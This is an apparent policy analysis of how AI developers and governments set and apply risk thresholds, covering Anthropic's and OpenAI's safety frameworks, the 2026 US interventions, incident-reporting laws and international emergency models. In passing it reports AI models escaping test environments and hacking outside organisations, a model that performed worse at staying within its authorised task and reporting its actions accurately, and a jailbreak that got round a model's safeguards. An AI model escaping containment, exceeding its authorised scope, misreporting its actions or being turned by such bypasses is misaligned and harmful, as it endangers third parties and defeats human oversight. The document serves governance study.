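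In the same month that Anthropic activated ASL-3, it narrowed the security standard by dropping the requirement to protect against sophisticated insiders in version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic argued that the danger at this level came mainly from large numbers of users getting round the filters, and that few employees would be capable of stealing a model. That is plausible, but outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic made the change because it had misjudged the threat earlier or because it would have struggled to meet the old standard in time.

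### Why version 3.0 dropped the promise to pause

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped its promise to keep the risk from its models acceptable regardless of what other developers did.

Anthropic (2026) explained that thresholds had turned out to be far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, but passing did not establish whether they were dangerous. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, and more powerful models were available by the time the trial ended. The company had hoped to use each threshold crossing to persuade governments and other companies to act. However, the evidence was too uncertain to make a strong case, and American politics had shifted towards competitiveness and growth.

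The safeguards for the higher levels might also be impossible for one company to build. RAND had described the top level of its security scale, meant to stop attacks by the most capable states, as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have technically kept its promise by defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 to be easy to meet, but it thought this would undermine the policy's purpose.

Anthropic's main argument was that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on leading models. Anthropic conceded that this situation had not yet arisen. It gave up the promise before any model had required a pause, because it expected to face the choice of whether to pause alone.

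Anthropic replaced the promise with two kinds of document. The first is a risk report, published every three to six months, that assesses the danger remaining after safeguards and explains why the benefits justify it. The second is a safety roadmap, which lists public goals that are not firm commitments. The company grades itself on these goals and had met two of them by April.

The new policy also lists Anthropic's own plans alongside its recommendations for the whole industry, so readers can see how they differ. For AI that can automate AI research, Anthropic recommends security at roughly the fourth of RAND's five levels and controls that even a company's chief executive could not bypass. Anthropic itself plans to fund ambitious security projects, log all critical development work and use AI to check the logs, but it does not guarantee that it will meet the recommended standard.

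### What the appendix on competitors requires

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, in force since July 2026, has an appendix that sets out when the company would still delay. The two promises to delay apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the policy's threshold for automated AI research.

| Situation | Evidence Anthropic would need | What it promises |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is ahead | Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
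| Competitors have strong safeguards | Strong evidence that all of those with such a model, or about to have one, can make the same argument | Match or exceed their safeguards, and delay until it does |
| A competitor has one better safeguard | Strong evidence that it reduces risk significantly and would cost Anthropic no more | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

The table has no row for a competitor that has an equally capable model and weak safeguards. Keeping the original promise would have hurt Anthropic most in this case, and Anthropic now promises no delay in it. It takes only one such competitor for the case to arise. Suppose four competitors are close behind, and each independently has a 70 percent chance of showing that its safeguards are strong. The chance that all four would do so is only about 24 percent (0.7⁴ ≈ 0.24).

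Anthropic also doesn't have to delay when it is uncertain, because both of its promises to delay require strong or clear evidence about competitors' unreleased models, which it admits it will often lack. It would struggle to show that it was clearly ahead, since Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie on Epoch AI's index. Anthropic adds that it would strongly consider pausing in cases these promises don't cover. It has since postponed training its next model, as described earlier, although nothing in the appendix seems to have required this.

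*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the AI governance research centre GovAI, argues that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to make promises it won't keep. It supports the risk reports and the roadmap but notes that they rely largely on Anthropic's own account. It also warns that competitors may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

That worry has a basis in how the companies reason. Anterola and colleagues point out that Google DeepMind considers its framework effective for society only if other developers offer similar protection, and that OpenAI considers other developers' behaviour when judging how much risk its own models add. If each company waits for proof that the others are being careful, none may ever have to delay, even if all would prefer a joint slowdown. Anthropic's old promise did not depend on what other companies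 did, so it could have ended this waiting. Whether it would have is unknown, because the company withdrew the promise before it became hard to keep.

### What OpenAI did when Astra reached "Critical"

OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, published in April 2025, describes two thresholds. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. OpenAI had treated models as High in cybersecurity since February 2026. That summer, it faced a security breach and its first Critical model within weeks of each other.

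| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model escape a test environment and break into Hugging Face's systems |
| August 7 | OpenAI announces that it cannot rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, and pauses work on the model that falls short of new security rules |
| August 18 | It reports a two-week pause in one kind of training for models meant for release, and keeps its largest planned run on hold |
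| August 28 | It restarts the large run |
| September 1 | It concludes that Astra is Critical and that its safeguards are sufficient |
| September 3 | It releases Astra |

OpenAI tightened security before it had proof. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) dates the decision to the night before the announcement, after a few days of internal tests. The later evidence was strong. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), Astra found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. OpenAI also built a test from 20 recently disclosed browser flaws, in case Astra had seen the older ones in training. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had known about.

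The framework therefore worked in the sense that a result promptly led to substantial measures. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring alone uses computing power equal to about 20 percent of what the monitored models use. But the two-week training pause came after the break-in at Hugging Face. The framework had not required the safeguards that might have prevented the break-in, because OpenAI had rated Sol as High and its rules required safeguards during development only for Critical models. That threshold was too high for the danger it was meant to address. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to all training and tests in which models at Sol's level or above use tools.

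Anthropic, which had no threshold for hacking, had a similar failure. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Pauses Some Development of Astra Model on Security Concerns* reports that three Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and hacked outside organisations. It quotes the security specialist John Strand, who argues that companies that warned of these dangers for over a year without putting the safeguards in place cannot be trusted to police themselves.

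Outsiders cannot easily judge whether Astra was ready 27 days after the first warning, because OpenAI's standard, that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, gives no figure. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5 percent of forbidden hacking requests that used tricks to get round its training, up from 59 percent for Sol. At that rate, an attacker making five independent attempts would have a 36 percent chance of getting at least one past the refusals. Further filters and account checks would stop some of those, but OpenAI does not state what overall failure rate it would accept. ailabwatch made this criticism in 2025 in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, arguing that without a stated level of assurance, the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

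In late September, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a decision that did not depend on a capability threshold. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* reports that the model did worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, one on staying within its authorised task and one on reporting its actions accurately. OpenAI's safety head, Saachi Jain, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to TechRadar's *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries*. This is good evidence that a company will sometimes give up a planned release for safety. The reports name neither the evaluations nor the pass mark, so nobody outside OpenAI can check whether the next model had to meet the same bar.

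In November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. The system card quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* rates the model Critical in cybersecurity and says it is the company's first public model to reach High in AI self-improvement. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published the same month, says developers now have to pass a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and from internal use to release.

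### Three frameworks compared

The three leading companies differ in what they measure, who judges the result, and what they have to do next. The Google DeepMind column describes the company's September 2025 framework, except for the entries marked 2024.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | No threshold | High and Critical, based on what the model can do | One threshold, based on the harm it would add |
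| Biological and chemical weapons | Two thresholds | Two thresholds | One threshold |
| What counts as crossing | The company's overall judgement, with no tests fixed in advance | Test results and expert assessment, compared with a described ability | A judgement that the model adds severe expected harm |
| Who decides | The chief executive and a responsible scaling officer | An internal advisory group makes recommendations, and a board committee oversees | The company, case by case (2024) |
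| What must follow | Keep up or improve current protections, report the risk, and delay in the cases listed in the appendix | Safeguards before release at High, and during development at Critical | Safeguards chosen to fit the case, or a halt or extra precautions if they aren't ready (2024) |

Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve a risk report if the decision to proceed relies heavily on the argument that competitors' models are dangerous anyway. This is a useful check on the argument most open to abuse. Anthropic must get an outside review when a report involves a highly capable model and the company has removed so much from the public version that readers can't judge its conclusions. It must also arrange a review, public or private, if the Trust requests one.

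Beyond these three companies, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that frameworks also differ in how often developers test and in whether they would only pause development or even delete a model. The frameworks cover different dangers as well. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that OpenAI stopped treating mass manipulation as a critical risk in 2025. Several other developers added sections on it that year.

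### Similar skills, different responses

In April 2026, GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview each made ten attempts at a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. GPT-5.5 completed it twice and Mythos six times. OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 as High in cybersecurity capability, added safeguards and introduced special access for trusted users. Anthropic had no commitment that applied, because version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy had dropped hacking from its list of covered capabilities.

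Anterola and colleagues use the case to argue for a common minimum, under which any model that completed the simulated attack even once would need stronger safeguards. But Anthropic, which had no threshold, restricted Mythos Preview to selected partners and was at least as cautious in this case as the company that had one. A written commitment would have mattered if Anthropic had wanted to release the model more widely, because employees and the public could then have held the company to it.

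To compare thresholds that companies word differently, Anterola and colleagues translate them into expected harm. For each kind of attack they calculate

added harm = attacks with AI × success rate × damage − the same product without AI

and then add up the results. They start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year. On their assumptions, general public access to the most advanced models would add about $68 billion. If defenders used AI to cancel all the extra harm from phishing and ordinary malware, about $18 billion would remain. Their reference point is $1 billion, a figure they take from California's definition of a catastrophic incident. Only keeping such a model inside the company clearly falls below it, though access for vetted customers might also do so if audits showed that the controls worked.

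Most of the inputs are the paper's own assumptions, and the true figure could be $100 billion or $1 trillion rather than $500 billion. The paper also compares a year's total with a legal limit for a single incident. The calculation therefore doesn't show that public release is unacceptable, but it does reveal a problem with thresholds based on harm. A company that applied a strict one literally might never release its best models, so in practice it has to leave "severe" vague or count the benefits too.

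Anterola and colleagues could not set a minimum for biology. The companies word their lower threshold similarly, but no test that several of them accept covers the whole path to a weapon and is still hard enough for current models. Biological attacks are also too rare for anyone to check the estimates against experience.

For automated AI research, they propose a minimum of five times the usual pace of progress for three months, which all three companies' wording would allow. That yields 15 months' worth of progress, 12 more than normal. Anthropic's threshold of twice the usual pace also yields 12 extra months, but over a year. The common minimum is easy to agree on because it would be reached so late. At five times the usual pace, a time horizon that normally doubles every four months would double every 24 days and grow more than 13-fold in three months. METR's estimate for Anthropic in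 October, 1.9 times the earlier pace, is close to the company's threshold but far below the common one.

### Whether old thresholds should still count

Anthropic has published nine versions of its policy in less than three years, five of them between February and July 2026. Some revisions changed thresholds that models had reached or nearly reached.

The clearest case is Anthropic's threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons. Until May 2026, a model crossed it if it could "significantly help" attackers, such as moderately resourced teams with expert support, create weapons whose damage would far exceed that of past catastrophes. In April, Anthropic wrote in the documentation for Claude Opus 4.7 that many models already fit this wording if it was taken at face value. It concluded that the wording didn't match the danger it had in mind and that Opus 4.7 had not crossed the threshold.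 The version of May 26 sets a much higher bar, requiring a model to be able to replace one of a small number of world-leading specialists.

Such cases support an argument for retroactive commitments. If models have already done what a company once said would justify a halt or stronger safeguards, the company should act on that earlier judgement, which it made before it had a product to protect. Models that escape a test environment and break into other companies would have alarmed almost any safety team in 2023. OpenAI's first framework also let it continue developing a model only if the risk after safeguards was "high" or lower, but the current one lets it develop a Critical model behind adequate protections.

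One reply to critics is that the early thresholds were guesses. Anthropic points out that language models were essentially chat interfaces in 2023. Its first policy required ASL-3 safeguards for a model that could copy itself and survive on its own. A year later, the company decided that this ability, at the level it had specified, did not justify those safeguards and should instead trigger further testing.

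The reply is fair, but a company could use it to excuse any revision. It is more convincing when the company gives its reasons before a model comes near the threshold. Anthropic had said in April that the threshold for new weapons was badly worded, which counts in its favour, but by then its models already met the threshold as written.

An old threshold could still trigger a reassessment without forcing a halt. When a model meets the earlier wording, the company would have to publish the result, explain why the danger is smaller than it once thought, and have someone outside the company review the explanation. If the early threshold was a mistake, this would take a few weeks of work.

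### When the party bound by a trigger can rewrite it

The companies responded to uncertainty differently depending on what they stood to lose. When Anthropic could not tell whether Opus 4 had crossed its threshold, it added filters, which it later described as affordable. OpenAI likewise treated GPT-5 as High in biology without definitive evidence. But Anthropic withdrew its promise to stop even if rivals continued, and gave the ambiguity of its thresholds as one reason. Self-imposed triggers have therefore worked for safeguards that took money or a few weeks, but no company has yet shown that they work for a measure that would make it lose its position in the race.

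Weaker consequences also make it easier for companies to be candid. OpenAI could announce that Astra was Critical because it was ready to release the model two days later. If a Critical rating had required a six-month halt, its staff would have had a strong reason to find that the evidence fell short. A government that treats these announcements as warnings benefits from the candour, but one that attached heavy penalties to a company's own classification might stop receiving them. It would need outside testers before it imposed such penalties.

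Companies could make their thresholds more credible while still being able to revise them. They could apply new wording only to models whose training starts after the change, so that no company rewrites a rule for a model it has already tested. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. An annual outside review checks whether the company followed its procedures but not whether its decisions were sound. Giving an independent body a vote on any change that raises a threshold would subject some of those decisions to outside judgment.

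OpenAI has already built one trigger that leaves little room for reinterpretation. When its monitoring system detects that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. Because a mistaken pause does little harm, the staff on duty have no reason to argue first about what counts as a critical boundary.

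## What governments have planned, enacted and done

Companies can change their own thresholds but not those set by law, and governments have put few AI thresholds into law. Most government plans call for officials to watch for dangers or for companies to report them, but leave the response open. The United States' intervention against two leading models in June 2026 is the best test so far of what a government does without an agreed trigger.

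### American plans before the first intervention

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 is mainly a programme for developing AI faster. It also calls for testing advanced models for national security risks and for adding AI to the government's procedures for responding to cyberattacks. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), a report from the Washington security think tank CNAS, calls the plan a high-level blueprint that leaves open how agencies would carry it out and under what authority. CNAS wanted officials to prepare contingency plans for AI risks so that policy could change quickly, and to plan for compulsory testing and information sharing in case voluntary cooperation with AI companies failed.

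The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 requires the Pentagon to set up an AI Futures Steering Committee. The committee must study how advanced AI, including AGI, might develop, and must draw up policies for evaluating, adopting and governing it. Its report to Congress is due by January 31, 2027. The work starts on a fixed date, so nobody first has to agree that AGI is close. But the committee plans for the armed forces and has no power over companies' models.

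### The June 2026 executive order

The hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview pushed the White House further in the spring. President Trump called off the signing of a first executive order, saying he did not want to slow innovation. The May draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a new model before other trusted partners received it, while some industry officials wanted 14 days, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The version Trump signed on June 2 set the limit at 30 days.

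The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave agencies 60 days to build a classified set of tests of hacking ability, with a threshold for designating a model a "covered frontier model", and a voluntary framework for examining such models. The director of the National Security Agency, the government's electronic spying service, would make the designation. Under the framework, developers could submit these models for examination and help choose the partners who would get early access. The order expressly does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval.

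This is a government-set capability threshold with a named official to apply it, which is more than most plans have. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, argues in its favour that any workable compulsory system would need a benchmark that can measure when a model becomes dangerous.

The threshold covers only hacking, though, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would not meet it. The 30-day period ends when the model is first released to partners, which allows time for a METR-style evaluation but not for a large uplift trial. A developer could also use a model internally for months before the period began, whereas RAND's rule for security measures applies as soon as the capability exists.

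### How the Commerce Department withdrew two models

Ten days after the order, the government used a different power, export controls. On June 12, three days after releasing Claude Fable 5 and the restricted Mythos 5, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the letter required a licence before any foreign person anywhere could use either model, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Associated Press' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) called the controls the government's most significant step so far to restrict access to advanced AI.

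On June 26 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let a group of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again. Four days later the department lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Lutnick confirmed this in a post quoted in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Fable 5 returned on July 1.

The legal basis was export control law, which mostly governs the sale of sensitive goods and technology abroad. The department can inform a company by private letter that a particular export needs a licence. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, it has used such letters fairly regularly for chips and chipmaking equipment bound for China, but never this broadly. Mayer Brown notes that the department had not previously treated an AI model itself as a controlled technology. Its published opinions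 from 2009, 2011 and 2014 held that using software remotely, without receiving the technology or source code, is not an export. The department assumed in its letter that it already had authority over remote access, which a bill pending in Congress would give it. A legal technology company with staff in Canada sued to overturn the directive.

### What prompted the order

The letter gave no details of the danger, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company's later account, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), traces the directive to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way round Fable's safeguards and got the model to identify several software flaws. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

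Anthropic then gave the same problems to other models. Several less capable ones found the same flaws, and all eight that it tested on the exploit could reproduce it, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5. If that is right, this particular bypass gave an attacker almost nothing new and added almost no harm. Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching this result, but it named the models, so the government could repeat the test.

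The government's account differs, though the two may be compatible. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that the government based the decision on its own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. Asked about a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House, he said, "It wasn't based on a phone call." S&P Global (2026) reports that he credited such assessments to the department's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and said the letter had not needed review by other agencies. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman of Reuters describe a wider worry in Washington that military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere could misuse advanced models. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported abilities give that worry some factual basis, but finds no precedent for using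 it to restrict every foreign person worldwide.

A cautious official could also have reasoned that if researchers found a harmless bypass within days, somebody else might soon find a harmful one. Anthropic expected that a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities, would eventually appear. That argument might justify pausing the release until testers knew more. It is harder to reconcile with ending the controls after Anthropic had trained a filter to block the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases. The filter also flags more harmless programming requests, and it doesn't rule out a different bypass.

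### Whether anyone had published a trigger

The agencies still had 50 days to set the threshold that the June 2 order called for, and the letter relied on a different law. Anthropic had spent the weeks before the launch testing Fable's safeguards with the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers. But no rule specified which test result would stop the release, and no published rule specified the conditions for bringing the model back.

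Anthropic complained that applying the same standard to everyone would halt almost all new releases, since no developer can prevent every narrow jailbreak. It nevertheless wants the government to be able to block unsafe models through a transparent process set by law. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it has begun drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks, based on four questions:

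- How much more can an attacker do than with tools that are already available?
- For how many kinds of attack does the technique work?
- How little effort does it take to turn the technique into an attack?
- How easily can other people find it?

Judging by Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon technique would score low on the first question. A scale like this could become a usable trigger if someone other than the developers did the scoring and each score had a response attached. So far Anthropic has specified a response only for the most severe class, for which it would start putting preliminary safeguards in place as soon as it confirmed the severity.

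Critics from different political camps objected more to how the government intervened than to its power to do so. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the result the worst version of a licensing regime, arbitrary and imposed after the fact. Saif Khan, a technology adviser in the Biden administration, thought that dismissing the risks had left the government unprepared and without expert staff, and described an "almost vibes-based system" of approval in remarks carried by PYMNTS. Some suspected a grudge, because the Pentagon had been in a dispute with Anthropic since February. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* concedes that the intervention may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same, but argues that secrecy makes abuse impossible to detect.

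The worked example for safeguards assumed that reaching a decision would take four months of the lead time. In this case the government acted three days after release, because it used a power that it believed it already had. But the measure cut off everyone, including the partners who were using Mythos 5 to defend computer systems. In the terms of the response capability audit, it was quick to deploy but had large externalities. A narrower power, such as one to suspend a single function or group of users, would have required preparation that nobody had done.

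### A voluntary system with a threat behind it

OpenAI, the next company to release a major model, limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners on June 26 at the government's request, and the administration cleared a broad launch in July. Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the route in the executive order. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had argued from the start that the voluntary programme would become compulsory approval in practice. The government's legal power to require approval is weaker than its practical power, because a compulsory permit system would need a basis in statute, as Just Security points out in an analysis of the order.

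The government finished its framework around the beginning of August and has kept it secret. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* reports that officials briefed a handful of firms and told them the framework would not be published. It also reports worries that firms outside the meeting would not volunteer for a process they knew nothing about. OpenAI submitted Astra for review, and its chief executive called the process productive. But CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* notes that neither side has to release the results or say who took part.

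The non-profit Protect Democracy sued for the documents. The government identified 30 records totaling 60 pages and withheld all of them, including a seven-page framework dated July 31, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026).

There is a fair case for hiding test questions, since a developer could train a model to fail them and an attacker could learn from them. Those reasons don't justify hiding who makes decisions, how quickly they make them, what follows from each result or how a company can appeal. Publishing these details would reveal nothing about how to hack and would let developers prepare for a restriction before it came.

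In the autumn the White House added more voluntary measures. Company leaders signed a one-page accord, which Trump called "morally binding", promising internal evaluations, outside audits and board reviews (CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*). Trump also created a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, which has 120 days to report on AI risks, standards for advanced models and the dangers of overregulation (Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*). Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, reported in mid-October that the task force had adopted its charter. If the 120 days are counted from then, they would end in February 2027.

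CAISI, since renamed CAISSI, would have to supply the evidence, but its budget is only $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. It hired a director in April and dismissed him within days, and the next one resigned after a few months, according to Associated Press' *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*. The centre has also stopped publishing its safety reports on AI systems. It is hard for anyone outside the government to rely on a secret threshold applied by an understaffed centre.

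### Bills in Congress

The Center for American Progress wants Congress to give the president a clear but temporary power to restrict an AI model, subject to mandatory disclosure, judicial review and possibly a congressional override. It describes two recent bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts at parts of this proposal. Officials would still decide when to restrict a model, but they would have to defend their decision.

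Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. The bill, which has not passed, would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with one of several listed "precursor" traits. It would also pause advanced AI development and create a federal department for AI.

The bill includes precursors to superintelligence because a ban that applied only once superintelligence existed would come too late. Supporters can point to warnings from inside the industry. When the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, he wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", as CBS News reported. If the danger is anything like that, a false alarm would be a smaller mistake than acting too late.

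Opponents argue that an early threshold would cover useful systems. Reason magazine made this argument in a November article, *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*. A reassessment trigger that existing models already meet would lead to a few weeks of review, but a criminal ban with the same fault would shut down products that people use every day. A ban in one country also wouldn't stop models from being built elsewhere, a major concern for an administration that sees AI as a race with China.

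Casar has since called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress. This would target the process that could make every other trigger come too late, without affecting most current uses of AI. It is hard to define where recursive self-improvement begins, because the answer again depends on what is counted. A ban based on the share of code that AI writes would already apply at Anthropic, while one that covered only AI working with no human involvement might not apply until it was too late to enforce. Lawmakers would need the kind of phase-by-phase measurement described earlier.

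### Incident reports as triggers

American states have gone further than Congress. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect at the start of 2027. All three apply to large developers of the most advanced models. Illinois will also be the first state to require annual independent audits, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). These laws may change, because a federal order of December 2025 is meant to pre-empt or penalise state rules that the administration considers burdensome. DWT (2025), another law firm, expects states to challenge any concrete steps.

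An incident has advantages as a trigger. It has already happened, so nobody has to extrapolate from a test score, and it persuades officials who would ignore a benchmark. The deadlines for reporting one vary a good deal:

| Rule | Deadline for the report | What the authorities can do |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury | Seek fines for breaking the law |
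| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours | Seek fines, up to $1 million for a first violation |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | Demand information, test the model, restrict or withdraw it |

In the earlier example of a model that copied itself to rented computers, the copies had reached several countries by the third day. A report sent at New York's deadline would arrive about when the best opportunity to contain them had passed, and one sent at California's would arrive 12 days later. Deadlines this long suit investigators who want to learn from an incident, but an emergency team needs a phone call within hours.

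The definition of a reportable incident matters as much as the deadline for reporting it. California counts the theft of a model's weights, or loss of control over a model, only if it causes death or bodily injury. It also counts a model deceiving its developer to get round controls, if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. If nobody is injured, most of this definition may not cover a break-in by a model that has escaped its test environment, like those AI companies disclosed in July 2026, though planners would want that kind of early warning.

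Receiving a report under SB 53 also does not give a state office the power to disconnect machines or inspect the model. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, an institute that studies law and AI, said after the summer's incidents that voluntary reports had proved insufficient. He called for compulsory reporting with the ability to investigate, information on how companies use models internally, and defined government response capabilities, all before the next major incident. The federal task force is examining incident reporting. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that it has told AI companies to disclose incidents, and its charter raises the question of whether the law should require them to.

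### Europe, Britain and China

The European Union's AI Act links warnings about AI models to an official power to act. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the European Commission without undue delay. The deadlines in the table come from a voluntary code that helps developers comply. The Act also provides for a scientific panel of independent experts, which can send the Commission a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at European level or meets the Act's criteria for systemic risk. One sign of systemic risk is training that used more than 10^25 computing operations.

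After an alert, the Commission can demand documents, evaluate the model and require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. It doesn't have to do any of these, so the alert is a reassessment trigger rather than a tripwire. The alert's main strength is that the people who raise it neither work for the developer nor have to decide on the response. Its main weakness is that it may come late, because the panel relies largely on evidence about models already on sale. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules against developers of general-purpose models only since August 2026.

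Britain has a general emergency power but no specific trigger for AI. In 2023 its National Risk Register, the public list of dangers the government prepares for, treated AI as a chronic risk, meaning a pressure that builds over time. The government moved chronic risks into a separate analysis in 2025. This category suits the slow effects of AI on jobs or public trust but is a poor fit for a sudden loss of control, because a chronic risk has no moment at which somebody has to act. The Government Office for Science has also published five scenarios for AI in 2030, ranging from disappointing progress to highly capable systems. Officials can use them to test policies, but the scenarios don't grant powers or set deadlines.

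In a sudden crisis, British ministers could make emergency regulations under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004. They can do so if an event threatens serious damage to human welfare, the environment or security, if the need is urgent, and if existing law may not be enough. The regulations lapse after seven days unless Parliament approves them, and after 30 days in any case. The Act was not written with AI in mind, but it has a published threshold and an expiry date, both of which the American intervention lacked. Britain did not use these powers even for COVID-19, so it is unknown how fast they would work.

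China's revised National Emergency Response Plan, issued in February 2025, brings AI security incidents into the system it uses for disasters and epidemics. The system sorts emergencies into four levels of severity and assigns responsibility in advance, with more serious emergencies going to higher levels of government. The plan leaves detailed thresholds to more specialised plans, so the criteria for a serious AI incident still need to be defined.

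### Agreements drafted before a crisis

None of these national systems can contain a model that has spread abroad. Chatham House, the British foreign policy institute, argues that governments should draft international agreements now and sign them when a crisis makes agreement possible. It claims that past crises usually activated existing mechanisms and rarely produced new ones.

Its example is the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which phases down a group of gases used in refrigeration. A fully drafted American proposal was ready years before governments were willing to adopt it, so negotiators had a text to work from when politics shifted. Informal talks alongside the official ones had also let countries explore ideas without committing themselves.

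Chatham House wants the draft for AI to fix the scope, main obligations and method of enforcement, and to include separate modules that governments can combine to fit the crisis. States could agree on the wording long before they agree to be bound by it, and leave the hardest questions, such as who bears the costs, for later. Crossing an agreed red line could activate a particular protocol, such as one for sharing threat reports once AI had helped to design a biological weapon. International organisations could prepare some procedures without a treaty. Governments would also adopt domestic emergency powers that start automatically under defined conditions and stay subject to the courts.

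The Kigali case supports only part of this argument. It shows that a finished draft saves time once governments want to agree, but can go unused for years while they don't. It was also not a response to a sudden emergency. Chatham House accepts that using a draft depends on political will at the time. The proposal is still attractive because drafting takes few resources, commits nobody and removes one delay from international negotiations.

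Deferring enforcement is riskier for AI than for refrigerants because governments can already measure gas production, but the tools for checking another country's AI training still have to be built. Without those tools, governments could have a treaty text ready when a crisis came but would be unable to verify compliance with it.

### How the WHO declares an emergency

The World Health Organization (WHO) already runs an international system of triggers, under rules that bind nearly every country:

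1. A country that detects an unusual outbreak has 48 hours to assess it. It asks whether the effect on public health is serious, whether the event is unusual or unexpected, whether it could spread across borders, and whether other countries might restrict travel or trade.
2. If the answer to any two questions is yes, it has to notify the WHO within 24 hours.
3. The WHO's director-general consults a committee of outside experts.
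4. The director-general alone decides whether to declare an international emergency and issues recommendations, which expire after three months unless renewed.

The threshold for notification is lower than the threshold for a declaration, which makes the first step easy to take. A named person also decides when the experts disagree. In July 2022 the WHO director-general declared mpox an emergency although the committee was divided. RAND's sample triggers for AGI don't specify who decides when experts disagree.

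The system has often been slow or ineffective. The WHO knew of the Ebola outbreak in West Africa in March 2014 but declared an emergency only in August, after more than 900 deaths. In January 2020 the committee on the new coronavirus split at its first meeting, and the WHO declared an emergency a week later, on January 30. Many governments then did little until March, and the independent panel that reviewed the pandemic called February a lost month. The WHO's recommendations were not binding, and a declaration could not supply tests or hospital beds that countries had failed to prepare. Governments have since added a higher level, the "pandemic emergency", partly because a single yes-or-no declaration gave them too little guidance.

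An AI version would face a further problem at the first step, because the first signs of an AI incident may exist only in one company's records, whereas doctors in many hospitals can notice an outbreak. The duty to notify would therefore have to fall on companies as well as states.

The four questions transfer quite well, though. For the Fable 5 bypass, the answer to the first would probably be no, since weaker models could do the same. The answers to the third and fourth would be yes, because the model was available around the world and a government was about to restrict access to it. Under the two-out-of-four rule, the American government would have had to notify other countries and give its reasons. Switching the model off would have remained a separate decision with a higher threshold.
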